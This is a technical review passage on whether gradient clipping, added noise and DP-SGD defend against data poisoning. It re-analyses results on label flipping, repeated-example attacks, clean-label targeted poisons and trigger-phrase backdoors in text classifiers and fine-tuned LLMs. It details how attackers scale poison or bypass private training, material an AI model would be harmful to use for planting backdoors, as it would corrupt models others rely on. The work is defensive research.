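Clipping doesn't always help against label flipping, even in linear models. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) showed in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that when a linear model is trained on one example at a time, clipping is equivalent to using a different loss function, which grows linearly once the error passes a threshold. When all inputs have similar lengths, this loss is close to a known family of losses from robust statistics. They proved that for this family, random label flips can make the linear classifier that minimizes the loss no better than guessing,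 even on some datasets that a linear classifier can separate perfectly.

This happens because the clipped loss still rises in a straight line, without limit. A badly misclassified example contributes a gradient of the full clipped size however far it lies from the boundary, and a few extreme examples can dominate the solution. Menon and colleagues found that a different kind of clipping, which makes the loss level off for such examples, does limit the damage. Their counterexample is a specially constructed dataset, so it doesn't contradict the result for coats and dresses. But it rules out a general guarantee and suggests what kind of data an attacker might want to create.

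### The Steinhardt attack

The second indiscriminate attack comes from Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. The attacker builds the poison while training their own model. In each round, the attacker searches the examples that would pass the defender's outlier filter for the one with the greatest loss under the current model, adds it to the poison, and updates the model on the clean data and the new example. In tests on images of the digits 1 and 7, most of the poison gathered around a single point at the edge of what the filter allowed. Copies of clean examples with flipped labels were a much weaker attack in the same tests.

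In the coat and dress experiment, the attack produced 4,320 poisoned examples at the 40% level. Of these, 3,970 were copies of one coat image and 350 were copies of two dress images. Without a defence, the relative accuracy drop was 0.178, more than six times that of random flipping. Clipping at 4 or 8 did not lower the drop, clipping at 2 raised it to 0.217, and adding noise did not help.

Repetition explains most of this failure, because clipping limits the contribution of each example but not the number of examples that push in the same direction. A batch of 300 contains on average 79 copies of the repeated coat. Their gradients are identical, so they can still add up to 79C after clipping. The roughly 214 clean gradients in the batch can add up to anything between about 15C, if all have length C and lie at right angles to one another, and 214C, if they all point the same way. The gradients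 of coats and dresses partly oppose each other, so the clean sum is well below 214C.

The model also learns the repeated examples, whereas it did not learn most of the randomly flipped ones. Hong and colleagues found that it gave more than 90% of the poisoned examples the attacker's label but classified fewer than 80% of the clean ones correctly. Once the model fits the repeated coat, the gradients of all its copies become short and clipping no longer affects them. The clean examples that the poisoned model gets wrong now have the long gradients, so clipping reduces how much they can correct the model. This is probably why the tighter norm of 2 made the attack more harmful.

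*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explains why so few distinct examples are enough. It proves that an attacker who can steer a two-class logistic regression to some set of parameters can do so with only two distinct poisoned examples, one per class, repeated as often as necessary. This takes no more poisoned examples in total than the original attack. The proof assumes that the examples the filter accepts form a convex set, and it allows fractional copies. Training also favors fitting repeated poison, because learning one copy reduces the loss on all of them.

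#### The magnitude ratio under this attack

The magnitude ratio is the length of the poison gradient divided by the length of the clean one. Under the Steinhardt attack, its average rose from 2.497 in ordinary training to 3.645 with clipping at C = 4, so the poison gradient became longer relative to the clean one. Hong and colleagues take the rise to imply that the poison gradients were smaller in the clipped model and that the poison therefore had less influence on it. This doesn't follow, because the poison gradient could have shrunk only if the clean gradient shrank by a larger proportion, and the direction of the update depends on their relative lengths.

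The rise is easier to explain as a sign that clipping failed. The paper states that an effective defence should reduce the difference in magnitude, and it treats the fall from 2.527 to 2.221 under random flipping as a success. By that standard, clipping made things worse under the Steinhardt attack, which agrees with the accuracy results.

#### How realistic the attack is

Hong and colleagues call the attack strong but unrealistic, because nobody would expect a dataset to contain 3,970 copies of one coat. A defender could delete exact duplicates before training, but Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker can add a little random variation to each copy and keep the poison nearly as concentrated. Variations this small would hardly change the copies' gradients, which would still point in almost the same direction.

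The 40% level is a stronger reason to doubt that the attack is practical, at least for images. On the digits 1 and 7, Steinhardt and colleagues could not push the error above 4% even with 30% poison, when the filter used the true centre of each class. Text was more vulnerable. With 3% poison, they raised the error on film reviews from 12% to 23%, and Koh and colleagues later raised it to 29%. The defender in these experiments filtered outliers but did not clip gradients, so the results don't show how well clipping would work with so little poison.

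### Targeted attacks with one poisoned example

The targeted attack in these experiments is the one that hides the representation of a dog in a picture of a fish. It comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker starts with a target t, which the model should misclassify, and a base picture b from the class that the model should assign to it. The attacker then searches for a picture x that minimises

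‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f is the network's internal representation just before the last layer. The first term makes x resemble the target to the network, and the second makes it resemble the base picture to a person. The weight β sets the balance between them.

Shafahi and colleagues found that the attack's strength depends on how much of the network the victim retrains. When the victim retrained only the last layer of a network that separates dogs from fish, one poisoned picture was enough for each of 1,099 targets, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2%. The last layer had more weights than there were training examples, so it could fit the poison exactly. When the victim retrained every layer, changes in the earlier layers moved the poison's representation back among those of pictures with its label, and the decision boundary barely moved. The attacker then needed about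 50 poisoned pictures for success rates of up to 60%.

Hong and colleagues first trained each model on clean data for 100 epochs, then retrained it for 50 epochs with the poison in the training set. They attacked 100 test inputs per dataset and tried up to 100 candidate base examples for each. They counted an attack as successful if any of the resulting poisons caused the misclassification at any epoch without lowering overall accuracy by more than 5%. A real attacker with one attempt would do worse, and some inputs near a decision boundary may change class briefly during retraining even without the poison.

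By this count, the undefended success rate was 46.58% on Purchase-100 and 50% on CIFAR-10. The main results with DP-SGD were as follows.

| Dataset | Setting | Attack success rate | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | C = 0.1, no noise | 9.33% | Below 0.1 |
| Purchase-100 | C = 4, σ = 0.01 | 8.97% | Below 0.1 |
| FashionMNIST | C = 1, no noise | 1.33% | 0.04 |
| FashionMNIST | C = 2, σ = 0.8 | 0% | Below 0.1 |
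| CIFAR-10 | C = 0.1, no noise | 21.00% | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | C = 0.1, σ = 0.4 | 21.21% | 0.15 |

On the two simpler datasets, clipping stopped most attacks with a modest loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it more than halved the attack success rate, but the model lost almost half its accuracy. Adding noise at the same clipping norm reduced that loss to 0.15 and left the success rate unchanged. Noise normally lowers accuracy, so this result suggests that the run without noise had some other problem, such as too little progress in training.

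The learning rate may have contributed. It stayed at 0.08 for Purchase-100, with batches of 100, as C fell from 8 to 0.1. Under plain SGD with C = 0.1, one poisoned example can directly move the parameters by at most 0.08 · 0.1 / 100 = 0.00008 per epoch, or 0.004 over all of retraining. At C = 8 the limit is 0.32. A movement of 0.004 can change the prediction only for targets that are already very close to the boundary, which explains the low success rate. But the same limit applies to every clean example. Part of the protection may come from the model changing less during retraining, which a defender could also achieve with a lower learning rate and no clipping.

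How much the shorter steps matter depends on the optimiser. Hong and colleagues describe these runs as DP-SGD, but they name Adam for a later experiment with the same model and the same undefended success rate, so these runs may also have used Adam. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so it would largely compensate for the shorter steps. Comparing each clipping norm at its own best learning rate would separate the effect of clipping from the effect of shorter steps.

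#### The change in the gradients

Hong and colleagues compared the gradients from an attack on one Purchase-100 target under SGD, where it succeeded, and under DP-SGD (C = 4, σ = 0.1), where it failed. The magnitude ratio, averaged over 50 epochs, fell from 7.46 under SGD to 1.14 under DP-SGD, so the single poison gradient was about as large as the average clean gradient. This is the paper's clearest evidence that clipping does what gradient shaping requires, although it comes from a single target.

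The evidence on orientation is weaker. The standard deviation of the cosine similarity fell from 0.073 to 0.01, and they describe the orientation difference as stabilised. The drop means only that the angle between the two gradients varied less from epoch to epoch. The poison gradient could still point as far away from the clean ones as before.

### Targeted attacks with several poisoned examples

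When Hong and colleagues let the attacker add as many poisoned examples as necessary, clipping no longer prevented the attack. Against logistic regression on Purchase-100, the attacker succeeded for at least 94.67% of the targets at every clipping norm. The average number of poisoned examples needed for success rose from 1.08 at C = 8 to 5.43 at C = 0.1, with a relative accuracy drop of only 0.011. Norms below 0.1 reduced accuracy further and did not raise the number. The batch calculation predicts this limit, because once all clean and poison gradients exceed C, lowering C shrinks them by the same factor.

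With clipping, an attacker needs about five times as many poisoned examples. Five among 10,000 is still a very small share, and an attacker who can insert one record can often insert five.

Strong noise stopped nearly all the attacks but left the models too inaccurate to be useful. With C = 4 and σ = 0.4, the success rate fell to 7.14%, and the successful attacks needed 27.5 poisoned examples on average, but the model lost 74.8% of its accuracy. A network with hidden layers, trained on the same data, resisted every attack at σ = 1 but lost 61.2% of its accuracy.

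The size of the model explains the loss of accuracy. Logistic regression on Purchase-100 has about 10,000 weights, 100 for each of the 100 classes. Adding noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the gradient produces a noise vector of length about √10,000 · σC = 100σC, which is 40C per step at σ = 0.4. The 100 clipped gradients in a batch could add up to a length of 100C if they all pointed the same way, but gradients from 100 different classes don't, so the noise can easily be longer than their sum.

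Hong and colleagues give a different explanation for why several poisoned examples get past clipping. They write that the attack puts more than one into each batch, so the combined gradient is large even after clipping. There are too few poisoned examples for this to be the usual mechanism. If 5 of 10,000 records are poisoned and each batch contains 100 random records, only about one batch in 1,000 contains two or more poisoned examples. With 27 poisoned records, it is still only about one batch in 30. An attacker who controlled how batches are drawn could make such batches more common, but the paper's threat model excludes this. The poisoned examples more likely work one at a time, each adding a small push in the same direction in a different batch, and these pushes accumulate over 50 epochs.

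The same paper says noise protects the model by preventing poison gradients from pointing in similar directions. But the standard algorithm adds noise only after summing the gradients, so the noise doesn't change how closely they align. The simpler explanation is that the accumulated noise is large enough to overwhelm the accumulated effect of the poison gradients, along with much of what the model learned from clean data.

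### Using DP-SGD in only one stage of training

Many developers take a model trained by someone else and retrain it on their own data. Because a different party controls each stage, Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD in each one separately, using logistic regression on Purchase-100 with C = 4 and σ = 0.01. The poison was present only during retraining.

| First training | Retraining | Success with one poisoned example | Success with several | Average number needed |
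|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.58% (34 of 73) | 100% | 1.79 |
| Ordinary | Private | 17.81% (13 of 73) | 61.64% | 2.47 |
| Private | Ordinary | 16.67% (13 of 78) | 100% | 3.47 |

The first two rows show that clipping during retraining protects a model even if its original training was ordinary. More surprisingly, the single-example attack in the third row failed about as often as it did under private retraining, even though retraining did not clip the poison gradient.

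Hong and colleagues suggest that private training makes the model more confident, so the poison has to move the parameters further to change a prediction. Their evidence is a small two-dimensional example in which the privately trained network had a narrower zone of uncertainty around its decision boundary. Gollapudi and colleagues similarly found that their clipped language models were overconfident, with confidence differing from accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the unclipped model. They explain that clipping reduces the influence of examples that would otherwise correct confident mistakes. Hong and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible, but neither experiment tested it on the Purchase-100 model.

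This protection holds only against a single poisoned example. With several, the attacker succeeded against every target when the retraining was ordinary. Small differences in the last column also call for some caution. The undefended model needed 1.79 poisoned examples on average, but the earlier experiment gave 1.08 for a model with weak clipping at C = 8. A defended model should not be easier to attack than an undefended one, so differences in set-up probably changed the average by at least 0.71. The rise from 1.79 to 2.47 is of similar size. The fall in the success rate from 100% to 61.64% is more convincing.

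### Noise scaled to the size of the gradients

Enough noise to stop several poisoned examples also ruins the model. Hong and colleagues attribute this to DP-SGD adding the same amount of noise at every step, even though the gradients of clean examples shrink as the model learns. Late in training, the noise can be many times larger than these gradients. They propose measuring the average length of the individual gradients in each epoch and adjusting the next epoch's noise accordingly. An attacker would have to control a large fraction of the data to manipulate this average. They leave the idea to future work and acknowledge that it takes more computation and gives up the privacy guarantee.

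The guarantee is lost for two reasons. First, the amount of noise would depend on the training data. Changing one example would change the average gradient length and therefore the noise, so someone who observes the noise could learn something about that example. Second, the guarantee depends on the noise being large compared with C, the most that any one example can contribute. Suppose C = 4 and σ = 0.4, so the noise has a standard deviation of 1.6. If the average gradient shrinks to a tenth of its length and the noise shrinks with it, the standard deviation falls to 0.16. One example can still contribute a gradient of length 4, which is now 25 standard deviations instead of 2.5.

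The second problem also affects the defence against poisoning. A poisoned example that conflicts with the clean data keeps its large gradient after the clean gradients have shrunk. If the noise scales with the average gradient, which mostly reflects the clean examples, it shrinks too and becomes small compared with the poison gradient. Scaling the noise down this way would make the model more accurate but remove much of the protection that the strong noise provided.

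Lowering C together with the noise avoids this and can also preserve privacy. In *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026) proved that C can change at every step without extra privacy loss, provided that the noise stays at σ times the current C and the algorithm chooses C using only what private training has already produced, such as the current parameters. The algorithm can't use raw gradient lengths. Their method sets C from a statistical property of one of the model's weight matrices.

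A defender who wants C to follow the gradient lengths more directly can measure them privately. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019) describes a way to do this for models trained on many users' devices. Each device reports whether its update is shorter than the current value of C, and the algorithm adds noise to the count before using it to adjust C. Without the noise, the count could reveal information about individual updates. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) describes the method's additional privacy loss as negligible.

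*An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) sets C to the median gradient length in each round. In its experiments, C and the noise both fell quickly as the model learned, and training needed fewer rounds than with the non-adaptive version. The median comes from the raw gradients, so the result of Partohaghighi and colleagues doesn't cover this choice of C, and the method's privacy needs a separate argument.

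A clipping norm that follows the median gradient norm should keep the influence of examples in a batch close to equal throughout training, because after clipping, a poison gradient could never be much longer than a typical clean one. The effect on accuracy would depend on how many clean examples have gradients above the median for good reasons. The Steinhardt attack would still work, because it uses thousands of copies of the same coat, and each copy adds its own gradient.

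## Backdoor phrases in text classifiers

Hong and colleagues worked with images and purchase records, while Xu and colleagues tried gradient shaping on text, where a trigger is usually a word or phrase that the attacker adds to a sentence. They reasoned that nothing in the clean data connects the trigger with the attacker's label, so the poisoned examples are highly surprising and cause large changes in the parameters. Limiting these changes should keep the model from learning the connection. Xu and colleagues reported no gradient measurements, so they tested their hypothesis that the defence disproportionately affects poisoned examples only indirectly, by checking whether attack success falls faster than accuracy as the defence gets stricter.

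### The attacks and the models

The experiments used three datasets. IMDb has 25,000 film reviews for training, labelled positive or negative and averaging 292 words. TREC has 5,452 questions, averaging 11 words, sorted into six types by what they ask for. DBPedia has 560,000 descriptions of Wikipedia entries on 14 topics, averaging 67 words.

Xu and colleagues trained three models on each dataset. The simplest, a bag of embeddings, combines the vectors of a text's words and ignores their order. The second is a convolutional network (ConvNet), which responds to short sequences of words. The third is BERT, a pretrained language model with 109 million parameters.

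The black-box attacker needs no access to the model. They put the phrase "differential privacy" in front of texts from one class and change the label. Negative reviews are labeled as positive, questions about places as questions about numbers, and texts about companies as texts about educational institutions. The attacker adds 100 such examples to IMDb, 25 to TREC and 500 to DBPedia, in each case less than 0.5% of the training set.

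In the white-box attack, the attacker uses the gradients of a trained model to find three trigger words that sharply reduce its accuracy on one class. The researchers ran this attack only on the two simpler models.

They corrected the attack success rate for ordinary errors by subtracting the share of the same test texts that the model puts in the attacker's class without the trigger. If the model puts 90% of the texts in that class with the trigger and 5% without it, the corrected rate is 85%. The corrected rate can be slightly negative.

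### Clipping alone and noise alone

Xu and colleagues first tested clipping norms from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ without noise, then noise multipliers from 0.001 to 1. The second set apparently kept the clipping norm at 1, since its results without noise almost match those from the first set at that norm. For each black-box attack, the table shows the setting that brought the success rate below 5% with the smallest loss of accuracy.

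| Dataset and model | Success without defence | Cheapest setting below 5% | Success with it | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, bag of embeddings | 38.6% | C = 10⁻⁶ | 1.3% | 87.8% → 82.7% |
| IMDb, ConvNet | 88.3% | σ = 0.05 | 4.9% | 88.0% → 84.2% |
| IMDb, BERT | 90.7% | σ = 0.01 | 4.3% | 88.2% → 86.4% |
| DBPedia, bag of embeddings | 90.9% | σ = 0.005 | 1.4% | 98.4% → 97.1% |
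| DBPedia, ConvNet | 95.0% | C = 10⁻⁵ | 0.2% | 98.3% → 98.5% |
| DBPedia, BERT | 75.0% | C = 10⁻⁵ | −0.2% | 95.6% → 99.2% |
| TREC, bag of embeddings | 98.7% | σ = 0.5 | 1.2% | 86.8% → 59.6% |
| TREC, ConvNet | 98.7% | σ = 0.1 | 0.0% | 91.0% → 42.0% |
| TREC, BERT | 100% | σ = 1 | 0.0% | 95.8% → 40.4% |

The paper reports that six of the nine attacks fell below a 5% success rate with an accuracy loss of less than 5%. However, its tables show a loss of 5.1 points for the bag of embeddings on IMDb, just over that limit. On TREC, the settings needed to stop the attack ruined the model.

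For the paper's main example, a ConvNet trained on DBPedia, the main text reports that clipping gradients to a norm of 10⁻⁴ cut the attack's success rate from 94.9% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The appendix, however, lists a success rate of 98.8% at that norm and 0.2% at 10⁻⁵. Clipping stopped the attack in both the main text and the appendix, but at different norms.

For BERT, the attack stopped working abruptly as C decreased. On DBPedia, it succeeded 99.4% of the time at C = 10⁻⁴ and never at 10⁻⁵, while accuracy was 99.3% and 99.2%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only accuracy, and so can't tell which of these models has the backdoor. The practical course would be to lower C until accuracy starts to fall. On IMDb this would mean losing some accuracy, because BERT's accuracy was 84.8% at 10⁻⁵, 80.8% at 10⁻⁶ and no better than guessing at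 10⁻⁷.

Xu and colleagues were surprised that the defence raised BERT's accuracy on DBPedia from 95.6% to 99.2%. The undefended model had probably trained badly in that run. Removing the backdoor can't explain the gain, because noise of σ = 0.001 gave the same accuracy while the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time.

Clipping also stopped the white-box attacks on IMDb and DBPedia, where it lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 5.7 points, but it again failed on TREC unless it ruined the model. The results for noise are less reliable here, since the paper prints the same success rates for both IMDb models, presumably by mistake. Some attacks were weak even with the loosest clipping. For the bag of embeddings on IMDb, the trigger was "unfunny" repeated three times, and the attacker's label was "positive". The model learns the opposite association from clean reviews, and the attack succeeded only 32.3%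 of the time. With "When" repeated three times on TREC, the rate was 97.5%. Questions that start with "When" ask for dates, which TREC counts as numbers, so clean questions already linked this trigger to the attacker's label.

#### Why short questions are harder to protect

Xu and colleagues suggest that the attacks on TREC were harder to stop because the trigger makes up a larger part of a short text. A rough calculation for the bag of embeddings supports this. If all word vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another, a two-word trigger accounts for √(2/13), or 39%, of the length of the text's combined vector when it precedes 11 other words, and 8% when it precedes 292.

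The gradient of the last layer is the error multiplied by this vector, so the trigger makes up the same share of the gradient as it does of the vector. Clipping shortens the whole gradient without changing that share. A clipped poison gradient from TREC therefore moves the model about five times as far towards learning the trigger as one of equal length from IMDb.

### Clipping and noise together

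Xu and colleagues also tested the two together on BERT against the black-box attacks, and each cell below gives accuracy followed by attack success.

| Dataset | Clipping alone | Noise alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (C = 10⁻⁴, σ = 0.005) | 87.4%, 50.1% | 87.5%, 90.8% | 86.8%, 33.9% |
| DBPedia (C = 10⁻³, σ = 0.005) | 99.1%, 99.4% | 99.1%, 99.2% | 99.2%, 44.5% |
| TREC (C = 10⁻⁶, σ = 0.1) | 92.8%, 95.1% | 87.2%, 80.2% | 87.4%, 30.8% |

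The combination did better than either part alone at the same setting, but between 31% and 45% of the attacks still succeeded. On IMDb and DBPedia, a stricter setting of one part alone was more effective. On IMDb, noise of σ = 0.01 gave almost the same accuracy as the combination (86.4%), with an attack success rate of 4.3% compared with the combination's 33.9%. The combination had a clear advantage only on TREC, where neither part alone came close to its 30.8% attack success rate at a similar accuracy.

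A noise multiplier of 0.005 provides negligible privacy, and Xu and colleagues do not report an ε for any run. But the noise affects each of BERT's 109 million parameters, so the noise vector has a length of about √109,000,000 · 0.005C, or 52C. The sum of the 32 clipped gradients in a batch has a length of at most 32C, so the noise is larger than the gradient signal at each step, although it partly cancels out over many steps.

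### What a clipping norm of 0.000001 does

Small clipping norms are common in private training, but a norm of 10⁻⁶ is not. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that the best private results for the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa came from C = 0.1. At that norm, clipping shortened every gradient in a text-generation task and between 20% and 60% of them in several classification tasks. A norm of 10⁻⁶ is 100,000 times smaller, so almost every gradient exceeds it and is shortened to length C. Clipping then amounts to normalisation, which replaces each gradient g with C · g/‖g‖, so only the gradients' directions and the number of examples matter.

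As in the fully clipped batch described earlier, a long poison gradient no longer outweighs the others. But if the model has already learned a poisoned example, that example's gradient is also scaled to length C. It keeps increasing the trigger's influence, and the gradients of clean texts hardly counteract it because those texts don't contain the trigger.

Normalisation should therefore slow a backdoor down without blocking it, so the outcome depends on the number of poisoned examples and the length of training. Xu and colleagues used early stopping, which ends training once the model stops improving, so some runs may have ended before the model learned the trigger.

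Normalisation can also harm training on clean data. Bu and colleagues show that when gradients from two classes point in opposite directions, normalisation can make them cancel exactly, so the parameters stop moving even though the true gradient is not zero. For example, fifty gradients of length C in each direction sum to zero, however large the loss on one side.

#### The role of the optimiser

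The effect of a very small C on step size depends on the optimiser. Bu and colleagues prove that, with normalised gradients, C multiplies the learning rate in plain SGD, so making C ten times smaller makes the steps ten times shorter. In adaptive optimisers such as Adam, C cancels out.

Xu and colleagues most likely used Adam or a similar optimiser, although they present their method as plain gradient descent and never name the optimiser. Their learning rates make sense only as 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, and plain gradient descent could not have produced the results at those rates. The ConvNet trained on DBPedia for three epochs, or about 26,000 steps. With plain gradient descent at C = 10⁻⁶, no step could be longer than 10⁻⁹, so the parameters could have moved by at most 0.00003 in total, yet the model reached 97.8% accuracy on 14 topics.

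If so, a second effect probably contributed to the protection. Adam divides each step by the recent gradient size plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. At C = 10⁻³, a gradient of length C spread evenly over BERT's parameters has entries of about 10⁻⁷, well above that constant, so C cancels out as expected. At C = 10⁻⁵, the entries are about 10⁻⁹, so the constant dominates the divisor and the steps become much shorter. Attack success for BERT on IMDb and DBPedia collapsed in the same range, between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵. The tightest norms may therefore have worked partly by lowering the effective learning rate, a doubt that also applies to the Purchase-100 results. Repeating the runs with a higher learning rate at each small C would show whether they did.

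The longer training times fit this explanation. At C = 10⁻⁶, the models needed 28.7 epochs on average, about 3.2 times the 8.9 needed for ordinary training, though Xu and colleagues describe this as roughly 2.2 times longer. The increase varied widely. The ConvNet needed no extra epochs on DBPedia, while BERT went from 3 epochs to 32 on TREC.

### Private fine-tuning of larger language models

Each of these experiments tested only one number of poisoned examples per dataset. *Amulet* varied the number on a much larger model, Llama-3.2-3B, with the trigger "cf" and the sentiment task described earlier. The model was fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The table gives attack success averaged over five runs.

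| Poisoned records among 67,349 | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor with 67 poisoned records but gave no useful protection with 3,367. The value of ε mattered far less than the number of poisoned records. Lowering ε from 8 to 1 changed the success rate by less than five points in every row but raised the largest accuracy loss from 2.0 points to 7.6, so ε = 8 is clearly the better setting against this attack.

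The very low rates in the table make the defence look slightly better than it was, because *Amulet* does not correct for ordinary errors. At ε = 1 with six poisoned records, the model misclassified about 10% of clean test texts but gave the attacker's label to only 1.3% of triggered ones, so its ordinary errors must mostly have been away from that label. This doesn't affect the main pattern.

*Amulet* attributes the pattern to how many gradients share a direction. A backdoor with 67 records is a small set of outliers, but 3,367 records form a group, and limiting each record's influence does not restrain a group that large. The repeated coats in the Steinhardt attack got past clipping in the same way. Xu and colleagues poisoned between 0.09% and 0.46% of the data in their experiments. In the Llama experiment, DP-SGD stopped nearly all attacks at 0.1% poison but only about half at 1%, so the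 defence Xu and colleagues used might well have failed against a few times more poison.

Llama is a large language model, but here it was used as a classifier with two possible answers, so the evidence for DP-SGD against poisoned training data still comes from classifiers. For models that generate text, the closest tests involve attackers who tamper with something other than the training data.

In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the attacker publishes a backdoored base model and later uses the backdoor to extract the private data that someone else used to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with DP-SGD reduced four measures of extraction from between 51 and 90 to about 4 or less, even at ε = 100. But it also reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics from 14.0% to 4.6% at ε = 100 and 1.2% at ε = 4.

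*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for an attack hidden in the code that comes with a downloaded model. DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced the attack's success to 0%, but it also removed more than half of the gain from fine-tuning on tasks that required a new capability. The sentiment classifier lost much less, only two points, at ε = 8. A pretrained model probably has to learn little to tell favourable texts from unfavourable ones, so short, noisy updates are enough.

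The same paper points out that an attacker who controls the code can also switch DP-SGD off during training. Another way to avoid DP-SGD is to add the poison after private training has finished. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that combines models trained by several institutions, then fine-tunes the result on poisoned text before returning it. The server reconstructs the institutions' data to write convincing poison, and private training at the institutions might make that reconstruction harder. But their private training would not clip the poison gradients, because the server computes those itself.

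## Separating the effect of privacy from the effect of clipping

When DP-SGD stops an attack, the protection may come from clipping alone, which developers can use without adding noise or guaranteeing privacy. Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that clipping explains much of DP-SGD's success and that differential privacy is not itself a defence. They tested a private training method that doesn't clip, then clipping without noise.

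### Vulnerability difference and friendly fire

A defence should weaken the attack without damaging the model elsewhere, and Oprea and Jagielski define a measure for each requirement. The vulnerability difference compares three models by their loss on the attacker's target:

V = (defended model, poisoned data − ordinary model, clean data) / (ordinary model, poisoned data − ordinary model, clean data)

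The denominator is the harm the attack does without a defence. Suppose the ordinary model's loss on the target is 0.2 after training on clean data and 0.6 after training on poisoned data. If the defended model's loss after training on the poisoned data is 0.3, V is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so a quarter of the harm remains. V is 0 if the defence brings the loss back to 0.2, and 1 if the loss stays at 0.6. A defended loss of 1.0 gives V = 2, meaning the defended model does worse than the undefended one, and a loss below 0.2 makes V negative.

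Friendly fire measures the harm a defence does outside the attacker's target. It is the probability that, when a defended model and an ordinary model train on the same dataset, the defended model's loss on chosen data exceeds the ordinary model's by more than a threshold T. For example, a friendly fire of 0.3 on an image at T = 0.1 means that 30% of defended training runs raise the loss on that image by more than 0.1.

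### A private method without clipping

The private method in the experiments is objective perturbation, which Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate published in 2011. It adds noise once, to the function that training minimises, instead of at every step. For logistic regression with weights w and n training examples, the algorithm finds the weights that minimise

(average loss on the n examples) + λ‖w‖² + (b · w)/n

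The first two terms are ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Before training, the algorithm draws the random vector b from a distribution with density proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2), where ε′ is what remains of ε after a correction. A smaller ε therefore tends to make b longer, which pulls the weights further in a random direction.

This is private because the gradient of the whole expression is zero at the minimum, so b must balance the other terms there. If someone replaces one training example, the algorithm can reach the same weights only if b changes by the difference between the old and new examples' gradients. Oprea and Jagielski scaled every input to length 1, and the error in logistic regression is never more than 1, so that difference has length at most 2. Changing b by that much changes its density by at most a factor of e^ε′.

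As ε grows, b shrinks to zero and the method becomes ordinary logistic regression. The private and ordinary models have the same limit on each example's gradient because they use the same inputs and loss. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of the noise almost completely, although at low ε the algorithm may also increase the penalty on large weights. DP-SGD, by contrast, differs from SGD in both the noise and the limit.

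### Results with five mislabelled copies

Oprea and Jagielski used a synthetic two-dimensional dataset and the handwritten 3s and 5s from MNIST. To attack a chosen test input, they replaced five training examples with mislabeled copies of it. They attacked one input at a time, trained repeatedly to average out the randomness, and reported quartiles over the targets. The main text gives 100 targets per dataset, but the appendix gives 20. They measured friendly fire on unpoisoned data with T = 0.1.

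| Dataset | ε | Accuracy | Median V (quartiles) | Median friendly fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.32 (3.81 to 5.30) | 0.31 |
| Synthetic | 1 | 95.7% | 2.00 (1.74 to 2.34) | 0.11 |
| Synthetic | 2 | 97.5% | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.27) | 0.03 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 (10.41 to 88.02) | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 (9.14 to 57.76) | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 (7.07 to 41.87) | 0.19 |

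Every quartile of V is above 1, so for most targets the private model did worse than the undefended one. Both measures also rose as training became more private.

A second test compared how much a single poisoned example raised the loss on each target with how often private models classified that target correctly without an attack. The correlation was −0.96 on the synthetic data at ε = 0.5 and −0.83 on MNIST at ε = 1 (with the loss increase on a logarithmic scale). The inputs that are easiest to poison are therefore also the ones that private models most often misclassify. This is probably because they lie near the decision boundary, where a small change to the weights from either poisoning or noise can alter the prediction.

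### Harm from noise and harm from poison

The vulnerability difference, V, compares a private model with an ordinary one, so its numerator includes any accuracy the private model loses even without an attack. Suppose poison raises the ordinary model's loss on a target from 0.10 to 0.12. A private model has a loss of 0.30 on the same target after training on clean data, and poison raises this to 0.305. The poison raises the private model's loss by only a quarter as much, but V is (0.305 − 0.10)/0.02, or about 10.

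The MNIST results probably reflect this effect. At ε′ = 1, the noise vector b has a standard deviation along any one direction of about 56 for MNIST, which has 784 input dimensions, and about 3.5 for the synthetic data, which has two. The gradients of the five poisoned copies add up to at most 5, so the noise is far stronger than the attack on MNIST and similar in size to it on the synthetic data. This fits the much larger values of V on MNIST, even though private training reduced accuracy by about the same amount on both datasets. The noise is inversely proportional to ε′, and the MNIST medians fall at a similar rate as ε rises.

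The experiment therefore shows that noise harmed the targets more than the poison did, but it doesn't show that private models are more sensitive to poison. Measuring that sensitivity would also require the loss of a private model trained on clean data. Theorems about privacy and poisoning compare private models trained on poisoned data with private models trained on clean data. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) proves that private learners resist an attacker who can poison only a few examples, meaning that the two models behave much alike. Oprea and Jagielski accept the theorem and say that their results don't contradict it.

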